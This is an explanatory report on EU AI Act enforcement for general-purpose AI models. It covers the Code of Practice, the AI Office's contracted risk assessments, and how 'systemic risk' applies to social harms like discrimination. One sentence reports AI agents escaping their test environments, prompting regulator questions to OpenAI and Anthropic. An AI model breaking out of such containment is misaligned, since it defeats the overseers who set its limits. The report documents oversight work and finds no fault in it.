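# Assessing the social risks of general-purpose AI models for enforcement of the EU AI Act

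## The EU rules for powerful AI models and the meaning of "sociotechnical"

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, the finished products that a hospital, an employer or a border authority might use, and grades them by the risk of their use. One chapter covers the large models on which companies build those products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces that chapter. It has hired a consortium through a public tender to help it model and test the "sociotechnical" risks of these models. Such risks are harms, such as discrimination or damage to an election, that arise from a model together with the people and institutions that use it.

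### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream products (text reproduced with *Article 51* at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Familiar examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before their release. It sets no numerical threshold, but in practice the test is how much computation was used to train the model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

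According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around a GPT model. This distinction matters for social harms because people interact with systems, but the duties discussed here fall on the model's provider.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The full definition, in Article 3(65), adds conditions that social harms do not always meet. Under the European Commission's consolidated *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Or the Commission may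 decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), a hundred times the lower threshold. In mid-2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above 10^25. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a provider may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as training methods and hardware improve.

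Counting operations is useful because a provider can do it before anyone has agreed on how to test the model. But the count doesn't show who will use the model or for what. The presumption therefore applies to a model far above the threshold with hardly any users, but not to one just below it with a hundred million. Only the second route can correct for this, because it lets the Commission consider impact as well as capability.

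### What providers must do, and from when

A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Companies that build on the model receive part of the documentation so they can understand what the model can and cannot do. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

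Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. In CSET's summary, providers must:

- test the model, so as to find systemic risks and reduce them;
- judge how serious any systemic risks could be, and act to lower them;
- keep a record of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model against both hacking and physical intrusion.

They must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model.

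These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not formally enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, request access to models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's amended *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose AI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers kept that date in the summer of 2026 when they changed several other deadlines through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. All four models that CSET listed came out before August 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to them, although providers will probably have replaced many models of that generation by then.

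The AI Office spent the first year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve for when dialogue is not enough. The office is small for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported 145 staff in total, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team.

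The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), an article on the Portuguese news site ECO.

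### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how much work is enough. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts wrote it in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider. The third, Safety and Security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

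Signing the Code is voluntary. Its text, which Zacherl (2025) hosts in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, includes an acknowledgement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET's description of a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as showing compliance, therefore seems too strong. The practical benefit is in how the AI Office treats signatories. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and model access.

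On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, and one partial signatory. The lower number could reflect withdrawals, which are allowed at any time, or delays in listing, since the Commission warns that some names may appear late.

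xAI, the developer of Grok, signed the Safety and Security chapter but refused the other two, which it accused of "overreach", according to the trade publication TechInformed. The Code therefore covers xAI on systemic risk, but the company must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta signed nothing, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed also noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026. The Act still applies to companies that stay out of the Code. If anything, the AI Office has more reason to examine their models itself, because it receives less information about how they manage risk.

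### Two assessments of the same model

Two exercises under the Act are easy to confuse because both involve testing a model for systemic risk and may involve outside experts.

The provider carries out the first, under Article 55 and, if it has signed, under the Safety and Security chapter. It begins with a written framework that lays down how the company will manage systemic risk. The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four of them, the specified systemic risks, are compulsory for every signatory with a systemic-risk model:

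- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN);
- loss of control over the model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes risk scenarios that describe concretely how the harm could happen. It analyses them using published research, incident records, model evaluations and a risk model that traces the pathways from the model to the harm. It then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with thresholds it set beforehand. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Before the model reaches the market, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining its conclusion.

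The chapter leaves much to the provider's judgement. The provider decides what level of risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that it cannot loosen the standard just before a launch. CSET considered the chapter a clear advance on existing practice, citing reviews from around 2025 in which acceptable risk thresholds were almost never defined. It was less satisfied with the publication requirements, since companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only in limited circumstances. Discrimination is not among the four specified risks, so whether a provider studies it depends on whether the provider's own search identifies it as a systemic risk.

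The Commission carries out the second assessment. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting the AI Board, either to check a provider's compliance when the documents and answers it has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code.

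Under the Code, outside experts contribute to the provider's own assessment, even when they are critical of the company, whereas experts under Article 92 work for the Commission. The Code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models so that weaknesses can be found after release. ECO quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the AI Office asked companies in its first requests how they had used outside experts.

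The consortium's work on sociotechnical risks serves the second assessment. Its contract is part of a wider effort to buy in expertise. The European Commission also mentions a contract lot for the safety and security of AI agents in its call for tenders on AI safety. The consortium's contract to build risk models and tests gives the AI Office the means to carry out an evaluation under Article 92, and a basis for judging whether a provider's Model Report has left something important out. The evaluation itself still requires one of the two grounds and a consultation of the Board.

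### What makes a risk "sociotechnical"

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The evaluator can learn much of the answer by testing the model alone: asking it hard questions about synthesis and handling, having specialists mark the answers, and comparing the score with a trained chemist's. People also matter, since good answers may be of little use to someone without a laboratory, and some evaluators run "uplift" studies that compare people working with and without the model. Still, it is informative to know whether the model's answers contain the knowledge, regardless of who is asking.

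To test for discrimination in hiring, an evaluator can give a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and see whether it ranks them differently. This test is useful, but whether anyone is harmed depends on whether employers use the rankings to reject people or only to sort applications that a recruiter reads anyway, how many employers rely on the same model, and whether rejected applicants can object. Similarly, the damage a chatbot's false claim does to an election depends on who reads it, whether they believe it, and what else they have read. These risks are called sociotechnical because the harm arises from a model together with its users, institutions and setting, and cannot be assessed by examining the model alone.

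The best-known scheme for evaluating such risks comes from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the companies the Act now regulates. They took the underlying idea partly from earlier research on technology and society and partly from system safety, a school of safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handle hazardous materials had judged a whole system by examining each component separately and adding up the results. System safety engineers replied that this method fails where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom, because the interaction can cause accidents even when every part works. Weidinger and colleagues thought that evaluators of AI were repeating the mistake by testing only the models.

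They proposed evaluation at three levels, each of which brings in more of the context. Misinformation is their running illustration:

- *Capability.* Evaluators examine the model and its technical parts, including the training data. For misinformation they measure how often it produces factually wrong output.
- *Human interaction.* Evaluators study people using the system. Whether wrong output deceives anyone depends on who is using the system, in what setting, and on details such as whether the application labels synthetic content clearly.
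- *Systemic impact.* Evaluators look at effects on society, institutions, the economy or the environment, for example on trust in shared media. These depend in turn on matters such as whether a country has institutions that people turn to for authoritative information.

Weidinger and colleagues consider the first level critical for early warning but insufficient by itself to establish a risk of harm. They don't rank the levels or think evaluators need to work through them in order. The levels overlap. For example, when a tester tries to trick a model into producing something harmful, the result measures the model's capability, but the effort the tester needed belongs to the human interaction level. Human factors also affect the first level, since the opinions of the people who label training data shape what the model does.

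*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper by other researchers on how to handle disagreement between human annotators labelling a text, adopts the scheme's three levels, defines them briefly in its own words, and gives political polarisation as an example of an effect that emerges only at scale. The Code of Practice covers similar ground in different terms, though this doesn't show that its drafters drew on the 2023 paper. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must evaluate a model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies, operational features and real-world impacts, and must keep monitoring after release through user feedback and incident reports. A provider that tested only its model's knowledge would therefore fall short of the Code.

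In an invented example of the three levels, a voter tells a chatbot her views on taxes, housing and immigration and asks which party is closest to them. The chatbot names a party whose programme does not match her views, and it does this more often for some parties than for others. An evaluator can detect this skew by testing the model with questions from made-up voters. The evaluator has to study people to learn whether real voters notice the mismatch or follow the advice. To learn whether the advice could change an election result, the evaluator needs to know how many voters ask, where they live and how close the race is.

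## Commissioning the work: the tender, the contractors and their independence

The AI Office began looking for outside help more than a year before its enforcement powers started. In spring 2025, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported a coming tender worth €9,080,000. The call opened in July. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025), and the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

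The total is slightly uncertain. The Romanian public tender site licitatia.ro listed the July call at €9,330,000 (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The Commission may have raised one of the budgets after the spring announcement.

### What the Commission asked for

The tender, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, has six parts, called lots, and organisations can bid for each one separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, gives the budgets. Cyber offence had the most, at €2 million, followed by CBRN and loss of control at €1.8 million each. Harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks had €1.2 million each. The remaining €1.08 million was for software to test models acting as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. The total matches the €9.08 million announced in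 the spring.

The official notice is the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which shares its main title with the law. In it the Commission ties the work to three articles of the Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate models. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or to restrict a model's availability. For each of the five risk areas, the Commission wanted contractors to supply:

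- several workshops with the AI Office, leading to a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds;
- new tests that stay private to the Commission, so that providers can't prepare their models for them;
- existing public tests, fitted into the same risk framework;
- a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests;
- more complex studies on demand, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies;
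- regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and techniques for drawing out what a model can do.

### What is different about the sociotechnical lot

Four of the five risk areas are the Code's specified systemic risks, so the AI Office can compare its contractors' results with the signatories' own. For sociotechnical risks such as discrimination, which the Code doesn't require signatories to assess, the Office may have no signatory results to compare, and the contractor's risk model may be its only one.

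The lot also covers a wider range of risks than the others. SamuelK describes it as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech or health that can emerge at scale, while Werner describes it as societal disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. Neither description is official, and they hardly overlap. Yet the lot's budget is one of the two smallest among the risk lots, at most about €400,000 a year over three years. That would pay for a few researchers but not for large studies of users on several different harms.

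Much about the lot is not public, and the new tests will deliberately be kept secret. The Commission states in its notice that the scope of the tasks varies by lot but doesn't explain how, though bidders could consult fuller specifications. Neither the notice nor the winner's announcement gives the price of the signed contract, the harms it covers, the number of rival bids or the division of work among the partners.

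### The winning consortium

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that specialises in research and innovation policy, won the lot. The main public account of the contract is Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*. Its partners are:

- TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research;
- Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias and other ethical problems;
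- WIK-Consult, a German consultancy on the regulation of communications markets;
- a partner listed only as Spark;
- academics from Leiden University and the University of Oxford.

Work began with an inception meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

The contractors for the CBRN lot have described their plans in more detail, which makes that lot a useful comparison. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI leads a group with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add threat modelling (GovAI), knowledge of CBRN weapons (Nemesys Insights) and test engineering (EquiStamp). SecureBio (2026) has published its own list of tasks. In the table, the match between Technopolis's products and the Commission's six tasks is approximate, because Technopolis describes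 each product in only a phrase.

| Task in the Commission's notice | Sociotechnical lot (Technopolis Group) | CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* and SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops, risk model, scenarios, thresholds | A risk-modelling approach | Workshops with the AI Office; risk models, scenarios and thresholds |
| New private tests | Tools to identify and assess risks | Custom biological tests where current ones leave gaps |
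| Existing tests | No separate product | SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and others |
| Reference procedure and template | A technical compliance toolkit | Standardised reporting procedures |
| Studies on demand | Ad hoc evaluations as required | Red-teaming, including of how far AI could help attackers |
| Monitoring briefings | A risk monitoring framework with regular reporting | Regular briefings to the Commission |

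SecureBio brings a test it has already built and plans "human baselining", in which experts take the same test so that evaluators can compare the model's score with theirs. Technopolis mentions neither an existing test nor a human baseline. A short announcement is weak evidence, but the gap would make sense. Virologists can mostly agree on the right answer to a laboratory question, but there is no similar agreement on how far a chatbot's voting advice may favour one party before it matters. Comparing that advice with a human adviser's would also require choosing the adviser.

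No risk model or test from the sociotechnical lot appears to have been published since the announcement. This is little evidence about progress, because the Commission wants the new tests kept private.

### Staff or contractors

The AI Office could, in principle, do this work itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, close to the 38 that Soares reported for the AI safety team. Commissioner Virkkunen put that team at over 40 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she added that most of the unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Those skills suit the cyber offence lot but are less help in finding out whether voters follow a chatbot's advice, so the case for buying in expertise is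 probably strongest for sociotechnical risks.

The AI Office is trying to hire staff to enforce the Act and estimates about 40 contract posts over 2027, if the budget allows (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). One profile is "AI Sociotechnical Specialists", applied scientists and social scientists who can design and run experiments, surveys and analyses of AI's effects on society. The contracts start at one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total.

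Specialists who arrive in 2027 could work alongside the consortium for a year or more and learn how its risk models and tests work. If the budget is not approved, the AI Office may have a set of private tests in 2029 but few people who know how to update them.

Using contractors gives the Commission access to experts it would have had trouble recruiting itself. The contract agents it hires must be EU citizens, whereas the tender has drawn in groups from the United States and Britain. Part of the loss-of-control work, for instance, went to METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks developments in AI, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

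Britain's experience suggests that a regulator with more staff would still need to buy in some work. The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, but its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told suppliers in advance that it might buy model evaluations and human studies. It estimated the purchase at £19.5 million, more than twice the value of the EU's whole tender.

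### One consortium or several, consultancies or research groups

The Commission divided the tender by type of risk, and a single consortium covers sociotechnical risks. One team can give its risk models a common structure and apply the same standards to discrimination as to elections, but nobody checks its judgement. Two teams could have modelled the same harm independently, and the AI Office could have learned from where they disagreed, though €1.2 million would probably not have paid for both.

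Dividing the work by risk also creates borderline cases, such as the chatbot that recommends the wrong party to voters. This looks like harmful manipulation, which belongs to another lot, if the model is steering people, but like a sociotechnical risk if it simply has less information about small parties. An evaluator may not know which it is until after testing, so both contractors could end up studying the case, or neither. Some organisations work across lots, which should help a little. FAR.AI, for example, is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on harmful manipulation, though Technopolis has announced no such link.

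SamuelK warned before the bids came in that large AI tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. His firm advises bidders, so he had an interest in saying this, although he was offering the help for free. The results only partly support his warning. Specialist non-profits won the CBRN lot and work on loss of control. A consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, but its team included a research institute, an algorithm auditor and academics from two universities.

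A consultancy may be a reasonable choice to lead this contract. The work combines law, social science, statistics and software, and someone has to coordinate seven institutions and deliver regular reports for three years. The risk is that the consortium produces frameworks and toolkits, which consultancies are used to writing, and too few tests that an investigator can run on a model. It would be useful to know how the money is divided between the lead firm and its research partners, but the partners have not announced this.

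### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious conflict arises when a contractor also works with the companies that the AI Office supervises. The Irish Times points out that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, though it reports no wrongdoing. Such links are partly a qualification, because few people outside the companies have been able to test their most advanced models closely. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to keep its access has a reason to avoid harsh findings. It may also know the contents of the Commission's private tests while discussing with the same company how to test its next model. Technopolis does not state in its announcement whether any partner in the sociotechnical consortium works for a provider.

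Technopolis has a different link, because it supported the AI Office in preparing the Code and presents the new contract as building on that work. Independent experts wrote the text, so the firm isn't assessing its own draft. Still, if the consortium finds that discrimination is a serious systemic risk, the finding will reflect badly on the Code, which left discrimination off its compulsory list. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also investigated the drafting process and concluded that large technology companies had privileged access to it, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. The Commission maintains that all participants had equal opportunities. The newsletter doesn't connect Technopolis with the alleged imbalance.

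I would worry less about contractors who work for other governments, because governments have no model to sell, although the contractor must keep one government's secret tests apart from another's. SecureBio had an earlier contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SaferAI, its partner on the CBRN lot, received £63,542.92 to review the British institute's methods for assessing risk, according to DSIT's notice of the contract, *Justification* (2025). The notice also helps explain why conflicts are hard to avoid, since DSIT received only one bid and gave "absence of competition for technical reasons" as its ground for skipping an open call. If the Commission excluded everyone with other clients in this field, it might have very few bidders.

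### Safeguards

The AI safety tender probably had terms on bidders' independence similar to those in another tender from the same Commission directorate, since both fall under the EU's Financial Regulation. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095* (2025) is for a separate contract to build chatbots that explain EU digital law. Its bidders must declare that they have no conflict of interest and no "professional conflicting interest", roughly other business that could compromise their work on the contract. They must prepare their bids independently, no organisation may join two rival groups, and two bidders may not act as each other's subcontractors.

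Most of these rules protect the competition between bidders. The conflict-of-interest declaration addresses contractors' independence more directly, but it relies on what the bidder discloses, and a contractor can take on a new client in the second year of a three-year contract. Stronger protection would require contractors to report new clients as they arise and would bar people who have seen the private tests from working for providers.

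The chatbot contract's terms can also make a contractor dependent on the regulator. The Commission has 30 days to approve each report or send it back for revision. Within three years it may buy similar services from the same firm, worth up to half the original contract, through a negotiated procedure. If the sociotechnical contract has the same clause, up to €600,000 of further work could depend on satisfying the AI Office. The contractor may then hesitate to report that a harm the office cares about is too small to count as systemic, or that a test the office paid for doesn't work.

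The AI Act is stricter about formal evaluations. Under Article 92, independent experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the criteria of Article 68(2), which include independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A group with METR's connections could therefore be suitable for designing a test but have difficulty qualifying to run it in a formal evaluation. It is less clear whether test designers must meet the same standard, because Article 92 refers to the experts who carry out evaluations.

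## Deciding whether a social harm is a systemic risk in law

The AI Office can treat a social harm as a systemic risk only if it meets the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The definition also limits what companies must do, because Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce only systemic risks. A serious or even illegal harm can fall outside the definition.

### The definition clause by clause

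The definition contains four conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market;
- that impact comes from the models' reach, or from negative effects, whether they have already happened or can reasonably be foreseen, on public health and safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on society in general;
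- it can spread "at scale across the value chain".

The condition about reach and negative effects excludes few social harms. Discrimination affects fundamental rights, and a distorted election affects society as a whole. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for damage to occur, because reasonably foreseeable effects are enough. Reach is also an alternative to negative effects, so a model with very many users could meet the condition through reach alone.

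The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A risk spreads along the chain when, for example, a bias in one model appears in dozens of recruitment tools. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this "vertical" spread and contrast it with the "horizontal" spread of a post among the users of a social network.

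The market condition is awkward to apply to social harms. Hacker and colleagues suggest that it may come from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. If "market" means only commerce, an investigator would have to show economic damage from false information about an election. They prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the Union market, but concede that the wording doesn't prove them right, because it still seems to require a separate effect on the market. The condition is easier to meet where discrimination causes obvious economic harm, as when biased credit scoring cuts people off from loans.

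Most of the dispute concerns the condition about capabilities. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, often called the frontier. The law therefore links systemic risk to the frontier, but the word "specific" doesn't make clear how close the link must be.

Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests a looser link. It describes systemic risks as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. It also mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as risks that international approaches have identified. A recital helps readers interpret a law but cannot remove a condition from it, so recital 110 alone does not settle the question.

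### How the Code of Practice applies the definition

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, in the edition that Zacherl hosts, a signatory always treats the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4 as systemic. To identify any others, it must list the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which ones are systemic.

The search uses Appendix 1.1, which lists five types of risk, one for each area of harm that the definition names, from public health to society in general. Under these types it gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes, the environment, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The appendix covers nearly every harm that people call sociotechnical.

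Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of a systemic risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they restate the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing" characteristics, which inform the decision without being strictly necessary:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier;
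- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can develop faster than people can respond;
- it can set off other risks;
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

No single meaning of "specific" easily fits this list. If a risk had to arise at the frontier to be specific, every systemic risk would depend on capability, and there would be no reason to list dependence on capability as optional. If a risk only had to grow with capability or reach, having either of the two optional characteristics would be enough to meet the essential one.

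Appendix 1.3 groups possible sources of risk into a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), and the conditions of its release and use, such as its number of users. The Code lists discriminatory bias and the tendency to "hallucinate", or invent facts, as propensities. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers only to capabilities, and a model needs no special ability to be biased. A company could therefore argue that bias falls outside the definition. But the Code's list of capabilities also includes any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which weakens this argument.

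Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation covers many sociotechnical harms. Others, such as discrimination and damage to mental health, are assessed only if the company identifies them as systemic risks in its own search. If it concludes, in good faith, that none of them is specific to its model's high-impact capabilities, it does not have to write risk scenarios, run model evaluations or invite outside evaluators for them. The company must still keep track of key decisions in its assessment and give the AI Office that information on request, so an investigator can at least ask why it excluded a harm.

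### From the third draft to the final Code

The Code's third draft, from March 2025, had an even weaker requirement to search for risks. It divided them into "selected" risks, which every signatory had to assess, and others "for potential consideration". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the draft made discrimination and privacy risks optional and left out environmental risks altogether. Companies had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to select it for assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The paper argued that this discouraged companies from looking for such risks.

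The group also signed an open letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, with organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights. The signatories pointed out that, because external assessors examined only the risks a company had itself identified, nobody outside the company would examine any risks it had left out.

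The final Code of July 2025 dropped the two-part division. Signatories must now search for systemic risks, and the environment is one of the examples listed. For risks outside the specified four, they may use acceptance criteria other than measured risk tiers, which suits social harms that nobody can yet grade on a scale. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose president was an expert in the drafting process, welcomed the change in its assessment, *GPAI Code of Practice*, and concluded that the Code no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary.

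ALLAI believes the procedure improved, while Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the specified risks a "significant gap" and doubt that companies or the AI Office will do much about harms that depend on the indirect route. The two judgements are compatible. The procedure did improve, but the final test is still whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company that would not have selected discrimination as a systemic risk under the third draft can still leave it out under the final text, after doing more work.

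### Two readings of "specific"

On the narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if it arises at the frontier of capability, while on the wide reading it is systemic if a model's capability or reach makes it worse.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter took the narrow view. In a statement published with the final Code, they described the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the definition. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but they feared that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. To keep the regime focused, they wanted the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their request suggests they did not consider the question settled.

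The worry about numbers is reasonable, but it concerns which models the rules should cover, not whether a company already subject to them may ignore discrimination by its model. Hacker and colleagues want the law to separate these two questions, so that legislators could limit Article 55 to large or advanced models for practical reasons without implying that smaller ones pose no systemic risk.

The narrow reading mainly gives providers certainty. Hacker and colleagues write that, during the negotiations, a wider scope threatened to make compliance costs harder to predict. This is a fair concern, since a company can plan a test of chemical knowledge more easily than a study of its model's effects on free expression in 27 countries. According to CDT and its co-signatories, supporters of the third draft also argued that it eased compliance by adopting a framework many companies already used.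 The signatories replied that, with one exception, the company frameworks cited in the draft's defence did not set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Following existing practice would therefore have left the same gaps.

Another defence of the third draft was that other laws handle these harms better. CDT went through them one by one:

- The Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to finished products in listed fields, and a product's developer must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or information.
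- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to some AI models, but regulators decide this case by case.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights.
- The Digital Services Act requires such assessments, but only from very large platforms and search engines.

CDT somewhat understates what a product's developer can do, because the developer can choose a different model or check the model's output. But the developer can't retrain the model, and the draft Code didn't entitle the developer to learn what the provider had done to detect bias.

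CDT argues from the text that the narrow reading adds a second test. A model must first qualify as having systemic risk, and then each risk must separately be shown to be connected to the frontier. CDT thinks the first step should be enough, since lawmakers chose the computing threshold as a predictor of systemic risk. It adds that providers must report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, which would be odd if such harms lay outside the regime. The organisations behind the joint letter also cite the Parliament's and Council's negotiators, who wrote to Virkkunen that the definition needs no further narrowing. A court would probably give the negotiators' letter little weight, because they wrote it after the law had passed. The incident rule is better evidence, although a duty to report harm that has happened can reasonably be wider than a duty to predict it.

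CDT also challenges the narrow reading with research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. A harm that worsens as models improve may well count as specific to advanced capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues examine three possible meanings of "specific". Under the first, the risk must be of a kind found only in the most advanced models. This can't be right, because older models also give some help with cyber attacks and weapons, so the law would exclude risks that the Code requires providers to assess. Under the second, the risk can come from abilities that the most advanced models share with others, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this reading, but conclude that it conflicts with Article 51, which ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power.

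The remaining reading compares levels of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a risk is specific if this combination is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. This reading falls between the other two because it requires a marked increase in risk at the frontier but not a new kind of harm. It seems the best supported, and Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept it as the current law. The Code also tells signatories to resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by considering probability and severity.

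Awkwardly, this comparison means a risk that is high in every model, old and new, is not systemic. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if just as many people still use it. But the comparison makes part of the legal dispute something evaluators can measure. To show that a social harm is systemic, the AI Office's contractors would need to test an older or smaller model alongside the newest one.

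It remains unclear whether a model's reach counts in the comparison. A model with a hundred million users will harm more people than an equally biased model with a thousand. The link to capability is plausible when the model has more users because it is more capable. But a model may also be popular because a phone maker installed it by default, and the resulting risk is then hard to describe as specific to its capabilities.

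### What the Commission has said

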